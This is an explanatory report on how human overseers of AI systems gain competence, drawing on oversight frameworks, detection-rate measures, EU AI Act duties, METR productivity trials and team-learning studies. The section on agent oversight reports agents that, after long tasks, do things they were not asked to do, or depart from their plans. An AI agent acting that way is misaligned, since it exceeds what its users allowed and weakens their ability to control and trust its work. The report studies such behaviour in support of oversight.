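# How Human Oversight Teams Build and Keep Competence with Complex AI Systems

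## What an oversight team does and how its competence is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of monitoring an AI system, judging its output and stepping in when the system fails. An overseer does this as a job, and an oversight team is a group of overseers who share responsibility for one or more AI systems. Overseers include radiologists who check a program's readings of brain scans, recruiters who review an automated ranking of applicants, and programmers who read code written by an agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on overseers, but it is less clear how overseers become good at the job, because few researchers have studied AI oversight teams directly. Much of the evidence comes from the neighbouring fields of surgery, aviation, security screening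 and military automation.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this work in detail in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, an employee who happens to work near the system does not count as an overseer unless the organisation has appointed them to the role, trained them and given them a place in its structure.

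### From monitoring to escalation

One of the framework's examples is a hospital where an AI tool reads head CT scans, marks regions that may show a fresh bleed and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist monitors individual readings, while a clinical safety officer monitors summaries of the tool's performance over time. When a reading looks wrong, the overseer assesses the risk by asking whether the mistake could hurt a patient and whether it belongs to a pattern, then decides whether to let the output stand, look closer or override it. To intervene, the radiologist may correct one patient's report, or a clinical lead may suspend the tool for a whole group of patients and report the fault to the vendor.

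Much of an overseer's skill lies in deciding when to look closer, because no one has time to examine every output carefully. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as evidence gathering, in which the overseer collects cues, such as a result that breaks a rule of the field or a low confidence score, until there is enough evidence to justify acting. Monitoring can fail because the interface never shows a cue, which is the fault of whoever built it, or because the overseer overlooks the cue or misjudges what it means.

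The person who finds a problem can't always fix it. A radiologist, for example, can correct a report but can't retrain a model, so the case has to go to someone who can. The framework distinguishes three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look for trends across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. Escalation means passing a case from one layer to another.

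Operating an AI system and overseeing it are different jobs. The operator uses the system for a task, such as diagnosing a patient, while the overseer's job is to limit the risks of that use. One person may do both, like a radiologist who relies on the tool for a diagnosis and also reports its odd behaviour, but the two roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI's ranking. The manager can't do both if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

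Sharing oversight among a team adds the risk that each member will leave responsibility to the others. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case had two formally designated overseers, and writing down who decided what exposed this risk.

### Competence and the other conditions for effective oversight

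A skilled overseer can still be useless. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the overseer can really change what the system does or what follows from it, so a stop button that is not connected to anything does not count;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it;
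- self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or sheer boredom may prevent;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting motive that wins out.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. On their account, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep epistemic access, maintain self-control and use causal power well. An overseer without competence is unlikely to be effective, but a competent one may still lack the authority to act. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and Sterz and colleagues say that working out which factors help or hinder which condition will take considerable empirical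 research. It does show why even an excellent test of error-spotting measures only part of what makes oversight work.

### Why AI systems are hard to master

People have long supervised machines, and much of the difficulty predates current AI systems. Four features of these systems make the work harder to learn.

The workings of complex AI systems are opaque. An overseer of a large neural network usually sees only its inputs and outputs, whereas a mechanic can often trace a fault to a part. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a warning from the economic researcher Johannes Walter that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is unclear how a model reached its result. Some software explains a model's output, but Gaube and colleagues conclude from the research that explanations do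 not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

Complex AI systems can make errors that look like correct output. A broken gauge may flicker or stick at zero, but a language model can describe an invented court ruling in the same assured prose as a real one. Readers ordinarily take polish as a sign of care, but here it is little evidence of accuracy. The programming equivalent is a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal. The code runs and passes its tests but gives the wrong answer.

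Serious failures are rare, at least in systems that organisations consider fit for use. An overseer may go weeks without seeing one, so they have few failures to learn from and spend long uneventful periods watching, which people do poorly. These conditions lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely with a reliable system and is partly rational, since attention may be more useful elsewhere when the output is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for some time, the result may be what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Conversely, people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override correct output.

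AI systems also change over time. Developers now release them after shorter periods of development, and their performance can drift during use, as Gaube and colleagues note. An overseer who has learned where one version tends to fail may look for errors in the wrong places after an update. Interactions between several agents can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, and real-time oversight of such systems may not be feasible unless developers build in limits before deployment.

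### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Studies of skilled work may measure speed, task success, or missed errors, and these are easy to mix up. A team can become much faster without missing fewer errors. Missed errors matter most for oversight, so the basic measure is the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that an overseer catches. Anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags.

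Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, combines the two rates. Suppose that each output leaves the overseer with some impression of wrongness. Sound outputs tend to leave a weak impression and flawed ones a stronger one, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer sets a threshold somewhere and flags whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two ranges in standard deviations, and so expresses how well the overseer tells flawed from sound output, whatever their readiness to flag:

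d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 20 are flawed. Reviewer A catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, for a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(5%) is about −1.64, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Reviewer B has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(1.5%) is about −2.17, d′ is again about 2.2. The two reviewers distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones about equally well, but B needs stronger evidence before flagging one. The table compares them with a reviewer who approves every output without reading it.

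| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught, of 20 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 980 | 49 | about 15 | 0 |
| d′ | about 2.2 | about 2.2 | no value |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | about 40% | no flags |
| Outputs approved | 937 | about 975 | 1,000 |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 94.5% | about 97.5% | 98% |

A catches four more flawed outputs than B but raises about 34 more false alarms, so an employer should prefer A if one missed flaw does more harm than eight or nine false alarms. A hospital would clearly prefer A, but a company that sorts customer complaints might prefer B. If two overseers differ in how readily they flag outputs, changing their instructions may be enough to fix it, while a low d′ suggests that an overseer lacks skill or information.

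Only 22% of A's flags are right, but this reflects the scarcity of flawed outputs more than A's skill. Because most outputs are sound, even a 5% false-alarm rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. If the system improved until only 2 outputs in 1,000 were flawed, and A kept the same two rates, fewer than 3% of A's flags would be right. Colleagues who received those flags might well start to ignore them.

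The same measures help to diagnose automation bias. An overseer who still reads each output but demands more evidence before contradicting the machine will catch fewer errors, while d′ stays the same. If the overseer has stopped reading the outputs, d′ falls towards zero because they have no evidence to weigh. A manager cannot tell which of these is happening from a falling detection rate alone.

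d′ has limits. Its formula assumes that both ranges of impressions are bell curves of the same width. It has no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, so analysts adjust such scores slightly. It also counts a missed typing error the same as a missed lethal dose, unless the evaluator scores grave errors separately. A bigger problem in practice is that somebody has to know which 20 outputs were flawed. In daily work nobody knows this, and an error that everyone missed leaves no trace until it causes harm. Organisations can have experts re-examine a sample, or use known errors that they deliberately put into the work (seeded errors). Even then, the rarity of errors makes the estimates imprecise. With 14 catches out of 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for A's true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so after 1,000 reviews an employer could not say with any confidence that A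 catches more errors than B.

### Approval counts and hours of training

Most organisations already record how many outputs each overseer has approved and how many hours of training each has completed, but neither figure measures competence.

Ranking by approvals puts the colleague who reads nothing first in the table and Reviewer A last, the reverse of the order by errors caught. Ranking by the share of correct judgements gives the same order as approvals, because approval is the right judgement for nearly all outputs. Approval counts can also do harm once they become a target. Gaube and colleagues list productivity goals that reward rapid acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. Counting overrides would be no better, because it rewards false alarms. Sterz and colleagues mention that overseers in badly designed jobs may override output just to feel needed.

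Training hours only measure how much training the employer provided. An hour of slides on the risks of AI counts the same as an hour spent looking for real errors. Sterz and colleagues expect training to help, especially when it shows people the system's mistakes, but they also report that studies have found inconsistent benefits from training overseers. To find out whether its course worked, an organisation has to measure how often overseers catch errors and raise false alarms before and after it.

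### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, among them AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. (The Act also has the word "operator", but as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, makes plain, it is a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and other such parties, and not for the person at the controls.)

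Article 14(4) obliges the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
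- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The adopted wording on understanding, monitoring and automation bias, as reproduced by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, matches the earlier draft that Sterz and colleagues analysed. They find epistemic access in the points on understanding and interpretation, and causal power and self-control in the powers to override and halt. The text has hardly any counterpart to fitting intentions.

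The point on automation bias has drawn particular criticism. Sterz and colleagues find it out of place because it singles out one psychological hazard among many. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. The measures above support this criticism, since an overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still catch only half of what they should.

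Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or prescribes a test, so what counts as "necessary" competence remains open.

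These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both articles without changing their text. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment and credit assessment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which may define "necessary competence" more fully.

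Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to all providers and deployers, whatever the level of risk. Until July 2026 they had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy and do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The preamble to the Official Journal text justifies the change by the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) still stands for overseers of high-risk systems, so a deployer who offers only a general course on AI may satisfy Article 4 but fall short of Article 26(2) once it applies.

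### Five views of where competence comes from

Deployers will therefore have to find or develop competent overseers, and people who study skilled work disagree about how overseers become competent. One view is that skill comes from using the tool, so overseers improve with practice on a given system. Others hold that skill belongs to the team, and that people who have worked together catch errors that equally experienced strangers would miss. A third view is that domain expertise, such as knowledge of medicine or programming, matters more than experience with the tool, because only someone who knows the subject can see that a fluent answer is wrong. A fourth is that overseers learn to catch rare failures only if someone trains and tests them on known errors and tells them what they missed. The most pessimistic view is that oversight work keeps people from gaining skill, because the machine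 does the tasks they would have learned from.

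## The view that skill comes from using the tool

Much of what an overseer needs to know about an AI system isn't in any manual. Overseers learn by using the system which requests it tends to misread, when its output starts to drift, and which of its confident answers need checking. If this experience is the main source of competence, organisations should give overseers the system early and keep them working with it. Courses would matter less, and newcomers' mistakes would be a temporary stage of learning. The evidence that practice improves performance is old and solid, but most of it concerns speed, and none comes from people whose job is to catch rare errors in a machine's work.

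### The power law of practice

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the basic pattern in 1936. In aircraft production, the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by a roughly constant proportion every time the total number built doubled. In 1981 the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered curves of the same shape from tasks as different as making cigars, tracing a figure seen in a mirror and scanning a display for targets. They proposed a general law:

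performance on trial n = performance on trial 1 × n^(−b)

Performance here means a quantity that should fall with practice, such as time taken or errors made, and b measures how fast the person learns. Each doubling of practice multiplies this quantity by 2^(−b), so going from 100 cases to 200 reduces it by the same proportion as going from one case to two. Beginners therefore improve quickly, while experts need much more practice to improve noticeably.

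In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed that people improve with practice by building chunks, patterns they come to handle as single units. They argued that people master small patterns early because these recur constantly, but larger, more specific ones recur less often, so progress slows. Rosenbloom and Newell built a limited version of the theory into a computer program, which needed fewer processing steps as it practised a reaction-time task with 1,023 alternatives. If overseers learn this way, they should quickly master the routine features of a system's output and take much longer to learn to recognise an unusual failure.

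The power law fits groups better than it fits people. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that individual learners follow an exponential curve, on which each trial removes a fixed share of whatever improvement is still possible:

performance on trial n = floor + (performance on trial 1 − floor) × e^(−c(n − 1))

The floor is the level below which the person's time or error rate will not fall however long they practise, and c sets how fast they approach it. Averaging across people hides this shape because fast learners produce the steep early drop and slow learners the long tail, so the group's curve keeps falling after many of its members have stopped improving. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues agree that averaging produced the apparent power law, but point out that people do not always learn fastest at the start. A delayed exponential, on which people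 improve slowly at first and then speed up before levelling off, had the best support in a clear majority of the task types the paper covers.

A manager deciding when an overseer is ready needs to know which curve applies. Two overseers might both miss 20% of flawed outputs at their first case and 9.5% at their tenth. If one follows a power law, that overseer would miss 4.5% at the hundredth case. If the other follows an exponential curve with a floor of 8%, the miss rate would nearly reach that floor by the twentieth case and still be 8% at the hundredth. Their early records would look much the same, and a curve fitted to the team's average would describe neither of them.

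### How long it takes to meet enough errors

The 4.5% in this example comes from assuming that each doubling of practice cuts misses by a fifth, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The overseer misses 16% of flaws at the second case, 12.8% at the fourth, 9.5% at the tenth and 4.5% at the hundredth. These figures are invented. The research behind the curves mostly measured response times, so applying the curves to misses is an assumption.

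Overseers who learn to catch errors by encountering them get no such practice from sound outputs. If 1 output in 100 is flawed, they have to review about 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors, which is much more work than the week or two that 100 cases may suggest. With a more reliable system, they have even fewer errors to learn from.

| Flawed outputs met | Miss rate | Outputs reviewed if 1 in 100 is flawed | Outputs reviewed if 1 in 1,000 is flawed |
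|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At 50 reviews a day, 10,000 reviews take 200 working days, or most of a year. The 100,000 in the last column would take about nine years, and the developer would have replaced the system several times by then.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people learn from every flawed output they see. An overseer who approves a flawed output learns nothing from it unless someone later tells them it was flawed. This barely changes the numbers here, since an overseer would need to see about 107 flawed outputs to catch 100. Which ones they miss matters more. Someone who doesn't recognise a certain kind of error will keep approving it. Each approval will feel like a correct decision, so practice without feedback can make them more confident in the area where they are weakest.

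A falling miss rate does not prove that practice has built skill, since the overseer may be flagging more cases. To show that skill has improved, an employer would need evidence that sensitivity (d′) has risen.

### What long-standing users of Claude do better

Most people who use AI systems do so to get work done, and they constantly receive feedback of a sort because they can see whether they got what they wanted. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, looked for signs of learning among such users in its March Economic Index report. It sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

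The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier work, so the researchers compared people within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When the researchers also controlled for the model, the kind of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points. Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude over a piece of work and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction, although Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced people would automate more.

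This fits the idea that people learn by using the tool, but Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, if 50 new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and another 50 succeed in 50%, the average is 60%. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second remain after six months, and each holds the same number of conversations, the average rises to 65% although nobody has improved. Comparing people within the same task does not remove this problem, because those who do worse at that task may be the ones who leave. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether they improve.

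For oversight, the measure of success is a bigger weakness. Claude judged from the transcript whether each conversation had succeeded. It had no independent record of whether the answer was correct, so a conversation that left the user satisfied with a plausible but false answer may well have counted as a success. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether users catch more errors with experience. Time since sign-up is also a poor measure of practice, because a person who opened an account a year ago and used it twice counts as experienced.

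### Whether practice made programmers faster

A randomised trial avoids the problem of who chooses to use the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI in programming, run by METR, a non-profit research institute that studies what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude models of the time.

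The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The trial measured their speed but not how many errors they missed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line of code it wrote. In the recordings the researchers could analyse, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Beforehand they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after many hours of using it they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People learn little from practice when they can't see the result, and a developer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

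The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the participants were still learning. He argued that working well with AI takes much more practice than people expect, and 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. He pointed out that the one developer known to have had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI. If he is right, the trial measured developers at the low point of a learning curve, and a longer trial would have shown a gain.

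Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience could not by itself explain why this trial came out differently. More than 90% of the participants had already used language models, and before the results came in, outside reviewers had regarded prompting as the skill that mattered. He added that in any study of experienced users, people who have long relied on AI may have become worse at working without it, which would widen the gap between their performance with and without AI even if they had not become any better with it. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, and said that the trial provided no evidence about that.

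The trial's data give the learning explanation little support. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who already knew Cursor and those who didn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made no real difference, and there was no clear trend over the first 50 hours with the tool. After publication, a second developer told the researchers about having misreported their experience and used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and including both people changes the estimate for users with over 50 hours from a speedup of about 25% to about zero.

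That group had only two people, too few to fit a learning curve. The lack of improvement over the first 50 hours is evidence against the ordinary power law, under which improvement is greatest at the very start, but it is compatible with a delayed exponential or with no learning at all. Willison himself conceded that looking for a single cause was a shallow way to read the trial, but said that if he had to pick one, it would be how well the developers already knew their projects.

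METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. This difference is weak evidence that practice helps, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one) and either group may have gained nothing. The new recruits also worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. And because the tools had improved a good deal between the two trials, it is impossible to tell how much of the returning developers' change came from their own learning.

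METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI would help most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than these figures suggest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, though some of its assumptions were chosen to favour high values.

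In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, those with more experience of AI tools reported larger increases in the value of their work. The median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the other answers. An employer who asks overseers whether they have become good at working with a system is also relying on self-reports.

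### What security analysts and developers learn on the job

These studies show little about what people learn when they do learn. A ten-month trial by the cybersecurity company eSentire and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives a more concrete account. In the trial, 45 analysts who watch for attacks at eSentire's security operations centres in Ireland and Canada had access to the language model GPT-4 and asked it 3,090 questions.

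In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick, a vice president at eSentire Labs, said the new skills were practical and had little to do with clever prompts. Analysts learned to break work into pieces small enough to check, such as the meaning of one command or a summary of one set of logs. They asked the model for evidence and alternatives instead of a conclusion. They learned to notice when its answers sounded confident but were wrong, and they treated those answers as drafts until they had checked them against network data.

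The analysts' questions are consistent with this account. Only 4% of them were requests for an explicit recommendation. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research in the field, 31% were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), whose authors worked as analysts in a security operations centre, also describes the participants using the model to make sense of technical data while keeping the decisions for themselves. This evidence does not show that the analysts caught more of the model's errors in the tenth month than in the first. The account of what they learned comes from an executive of the company that ran the trial, and they may have kept the decisions for themselves from the beginning.

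The trial also revealed a problem with relying on exposure alone to build skill, because many analysts seldom used the model. Analysts asked 3,090 questions, an average of about 69 each, or fewer than two a week, and a minority asked most of them. Of all interactions, 41% ended after a single exchange. Some analysts rarely used the model after it made an isolated error or refused a request. Those who give up after an early failure miss practice that might have taught them when to trust the model, and the organisation is left with a few experienced users and many beginners.

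Some benefits of using a tool require hardly any experience. In a 2023 Microsoft trial, summarised in the same survey of the field, 149 novice analysts were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the company's AI security assistant. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the participants knew whether they had it, which are reasons to treat the figures with caution. But if novices improve this much immediately, better work with a tool does not by itself show that someone has learned to supervise it.

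Agents give their users more to supervise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers used agents daily. They had developed much of their oversight practice by trial and error, and they did a large part of that oversight before the agent acted.

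Several developers had learned to set limits in advance. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of basic instructions about the project. Developers also planned with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned the need for a plan when an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Others had noticed that after half an hour or an hour on the same task, an agent was more likely to do things they had not asked for, or that stopping a confused agent and starting again was quicker than correcting it. The learning-by-doing view predicts this kind of knowledge, and a course could hardly have taught all of it in advance.

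The rules that developers had formed for checking finished work are more worrying. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four:

- if the agent's plan is good, the work behind it is good;
- if the code passes its tests, it is correct;
- a quick look at the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes will reveal any problem;
- in an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

All four rules save time, but they fail in predictable circumstances. An agent may depart from its plan. Code can pass its tests and still have a silent defect. A quick look is most likely to miss errors that resemble good work, and the last rule removes scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice errors. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

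Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these rules to workload rather than laziness. Agents produce more code than anyone can read closely at the pace employers expect, so people settle for checks that are good enough. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes, letting agents run freely on a prototype but reading and approving every line that would go into a larger system. Still, the way people acquire such rules should worry employers. A developer who skims ten changes and hears of no trouble seems to have learned that skimming works, even if two of them contain defects that nobody has found yet. People learn from practice which shortcuts cause no noticeable trouble, and when failures are rare or go undetected, that can be nearly all of them. The researchers did not test the developers on known flaws, so the interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

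### The cost of early practice

If people learn by doing, somebody has to bear the consequences of their early mistakes. Surgery has the clearest record of this because beginners practise on patients and hospitals record the harm. *Rapid Surgical Innovation Puts Patients at Risk for Medical Errors*, Carr's news release from the University of California, San Diego, describes a study of robotic prostatectomy, in which a surgeon controls a robot to remove the prostate. American hospitals went from an estimated 617 of these operations in 2003 to 37,753 in 2009.

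Kellogg Parsons and colleagues at the university examined national data on adverse events in hospital over those years. During the period of rapid adoption, patients who had the robotic operation were twice as likely to suffer such an event as those who had open surgery. The release gives the year of the doubling as 2005 in one place and 2006 in another. The study measured harm to patients, not speed or missed errors. Patients were not randomly assigned to an operation, so differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap.

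Harm should peak during adoption if many people start on the same learning curve at once. In the invented example above, 100 new overseers who each meet their first 10 flawed outputs will together miss about 126 of the 1,000. If each had already met 100 flawed outputs, they would miss about 45. The difference is hardly noticeable when an organisation adds one newcomer at a time to an experienced group, but when it introduces a system everywhere in the same month, all its overseers are new.

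Christopher Kane, a urologist at the same university who took no part in the study, said that despite the danger, patients of experienced surgeons lost less blood, had fewer infections and went home sooner after the robotic operation. He added that keyhole surgery on the gallbladder and kidney had gone through a similar period of risk before it became safer than what it replaced. To reduce the risk to patients while surgeons learned, he called for extensive training, strict tests of competence and longer mentorship by experienced surgeons, rather than simply waiting for surgeons to accumulate cases. National totals cannot show whether some hospitals already managed this risk better and got through the dangerous period in fewer operations.

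## The view that skill belongs to the team

Two hospitals with equally respected surgeons can take up a new operation in the same month, and one may master it much sooner than the other. If skill belongs to the team, much of the difference lies in how the staff work together, and people who have worked with one another should do better than strangers with as much individual experience. Repeatedly moving overseers between teams to fill gaps in the rota would then reduce the teams' competence even if nobody left.

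Researchers call this shared history team familiarity. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) defines it as the average number of times that each member has worked with every other member. A team of four contains six pairs. If three pairs have worked together twice and the other three never have, the team's familiarity is 1. When a newcomer replaces one of the four, half of the pairs have no shared history, however experienced the newcomer is.

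### How working together could help

People who have worked together know who knows what. An overseer who is puzzled by an AI's dosage advice can go straight to the colleague who used to work in a pharmacy, while someone on a team of strangers has to guess from job titles, which may be misleading. Huckman and Staats (2011) argue in *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* that members with a shared history are better at finding, sharing and using knowledge within the group.

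Teams that stay together also have routines that nobody needs to explain. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes an orthopaedic surgeon who replaces a knee in 20 minutes, while most surgeons take one to two hours. He keeps two dedicated teams in adjoining operating rooms, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years, and says that few of his time-saving methods would be practical without them. He also does more than 550 knee replacements a year and uses a single brand of artificial joint, so we can't tell from his case how much of the speed comes from the team.

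For oversight, the most important benefit may be that people speak up, because a team gains nothing when a member notices an error and keeps quiet. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. The crews made 302 identifiable errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 cases.

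NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, discusses why a first officer may hesitate to correct a captain. Crews did not challenge 28 of the 51 tactical errors made by captains and first officers, and 20 of those 28 were omissions, such as failing to break off an unsteady approach. An omission gives no clear signal of when to object. The first officer has to decide that the captain is wrong and risk seeming to question the captain's authority, so it is tempting to wait and hope that the captain will notice. An overseer who doubts an output that a senior colleague has already approved is in much the same position, particularly if the fault is something the AI left out.

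Familiarity could make it easier for teammates to disagree, since people who have disagreed before without quarrelling know they can do it again. But it may not help pairs who have spent years deferring instead.

### Sixteen hospitals learning the same operation

The best-known study of team learning followed 16 American cardiac surgery departments as they adopted a minimally invasive heart operation in the late 1990s. Instead of clamping the aorta, the body's main artery, surgeons threaded a balloon into it. They could see and feel a clamp but not the balloon, so they depended on colleagues to read the monitors and report what was happening. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) describes how this disrupted the precise routines of conventional heart surgery, so that teams had to relearn how to work together.

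All the teams went through the same three-day training. *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2001) analysed how long the operation took for 660 patients. Teams got faster as they accumulated cases, as the learning-by-doing view predicts, but the slope of the learning curve (b in the power law) differed significantly between hospitals.

A modest difference in slope has large effects. In an invented example, two hospitals each need 300 minutes for their first operation, but the first cuts its time by 10% with every doubling of experience and the second by 5%. By the 32nd operation, the first hospital needs about 177 minutes and the second about 232. The first hospital was already below 232 minutes by its sixth operation. The example illustrates Pisano and his co-authors' conclusion that an organisation can outperform more experienced rivals if it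 makes better use of its opportunities to learn. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, quotes this conclusion in its release *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001).

Case counts are therefore a poor measure of how competent a team has become. But the researchers measured time in the operating room, not harm to patients or missed errors, and a difference between hospitals may not come from teamwork. To explain the difference, they had to look at what the teams did.

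### What the more successful teams did

Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano carried out 165 interviews at the 16 hospitals over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals by how well the new operation had taken hold, using clinical data on all 669 operations from each hospital's first six months. The ranking measures successful adoption, so the top hospitals weren't necessarily those whose operating times fell fastest.

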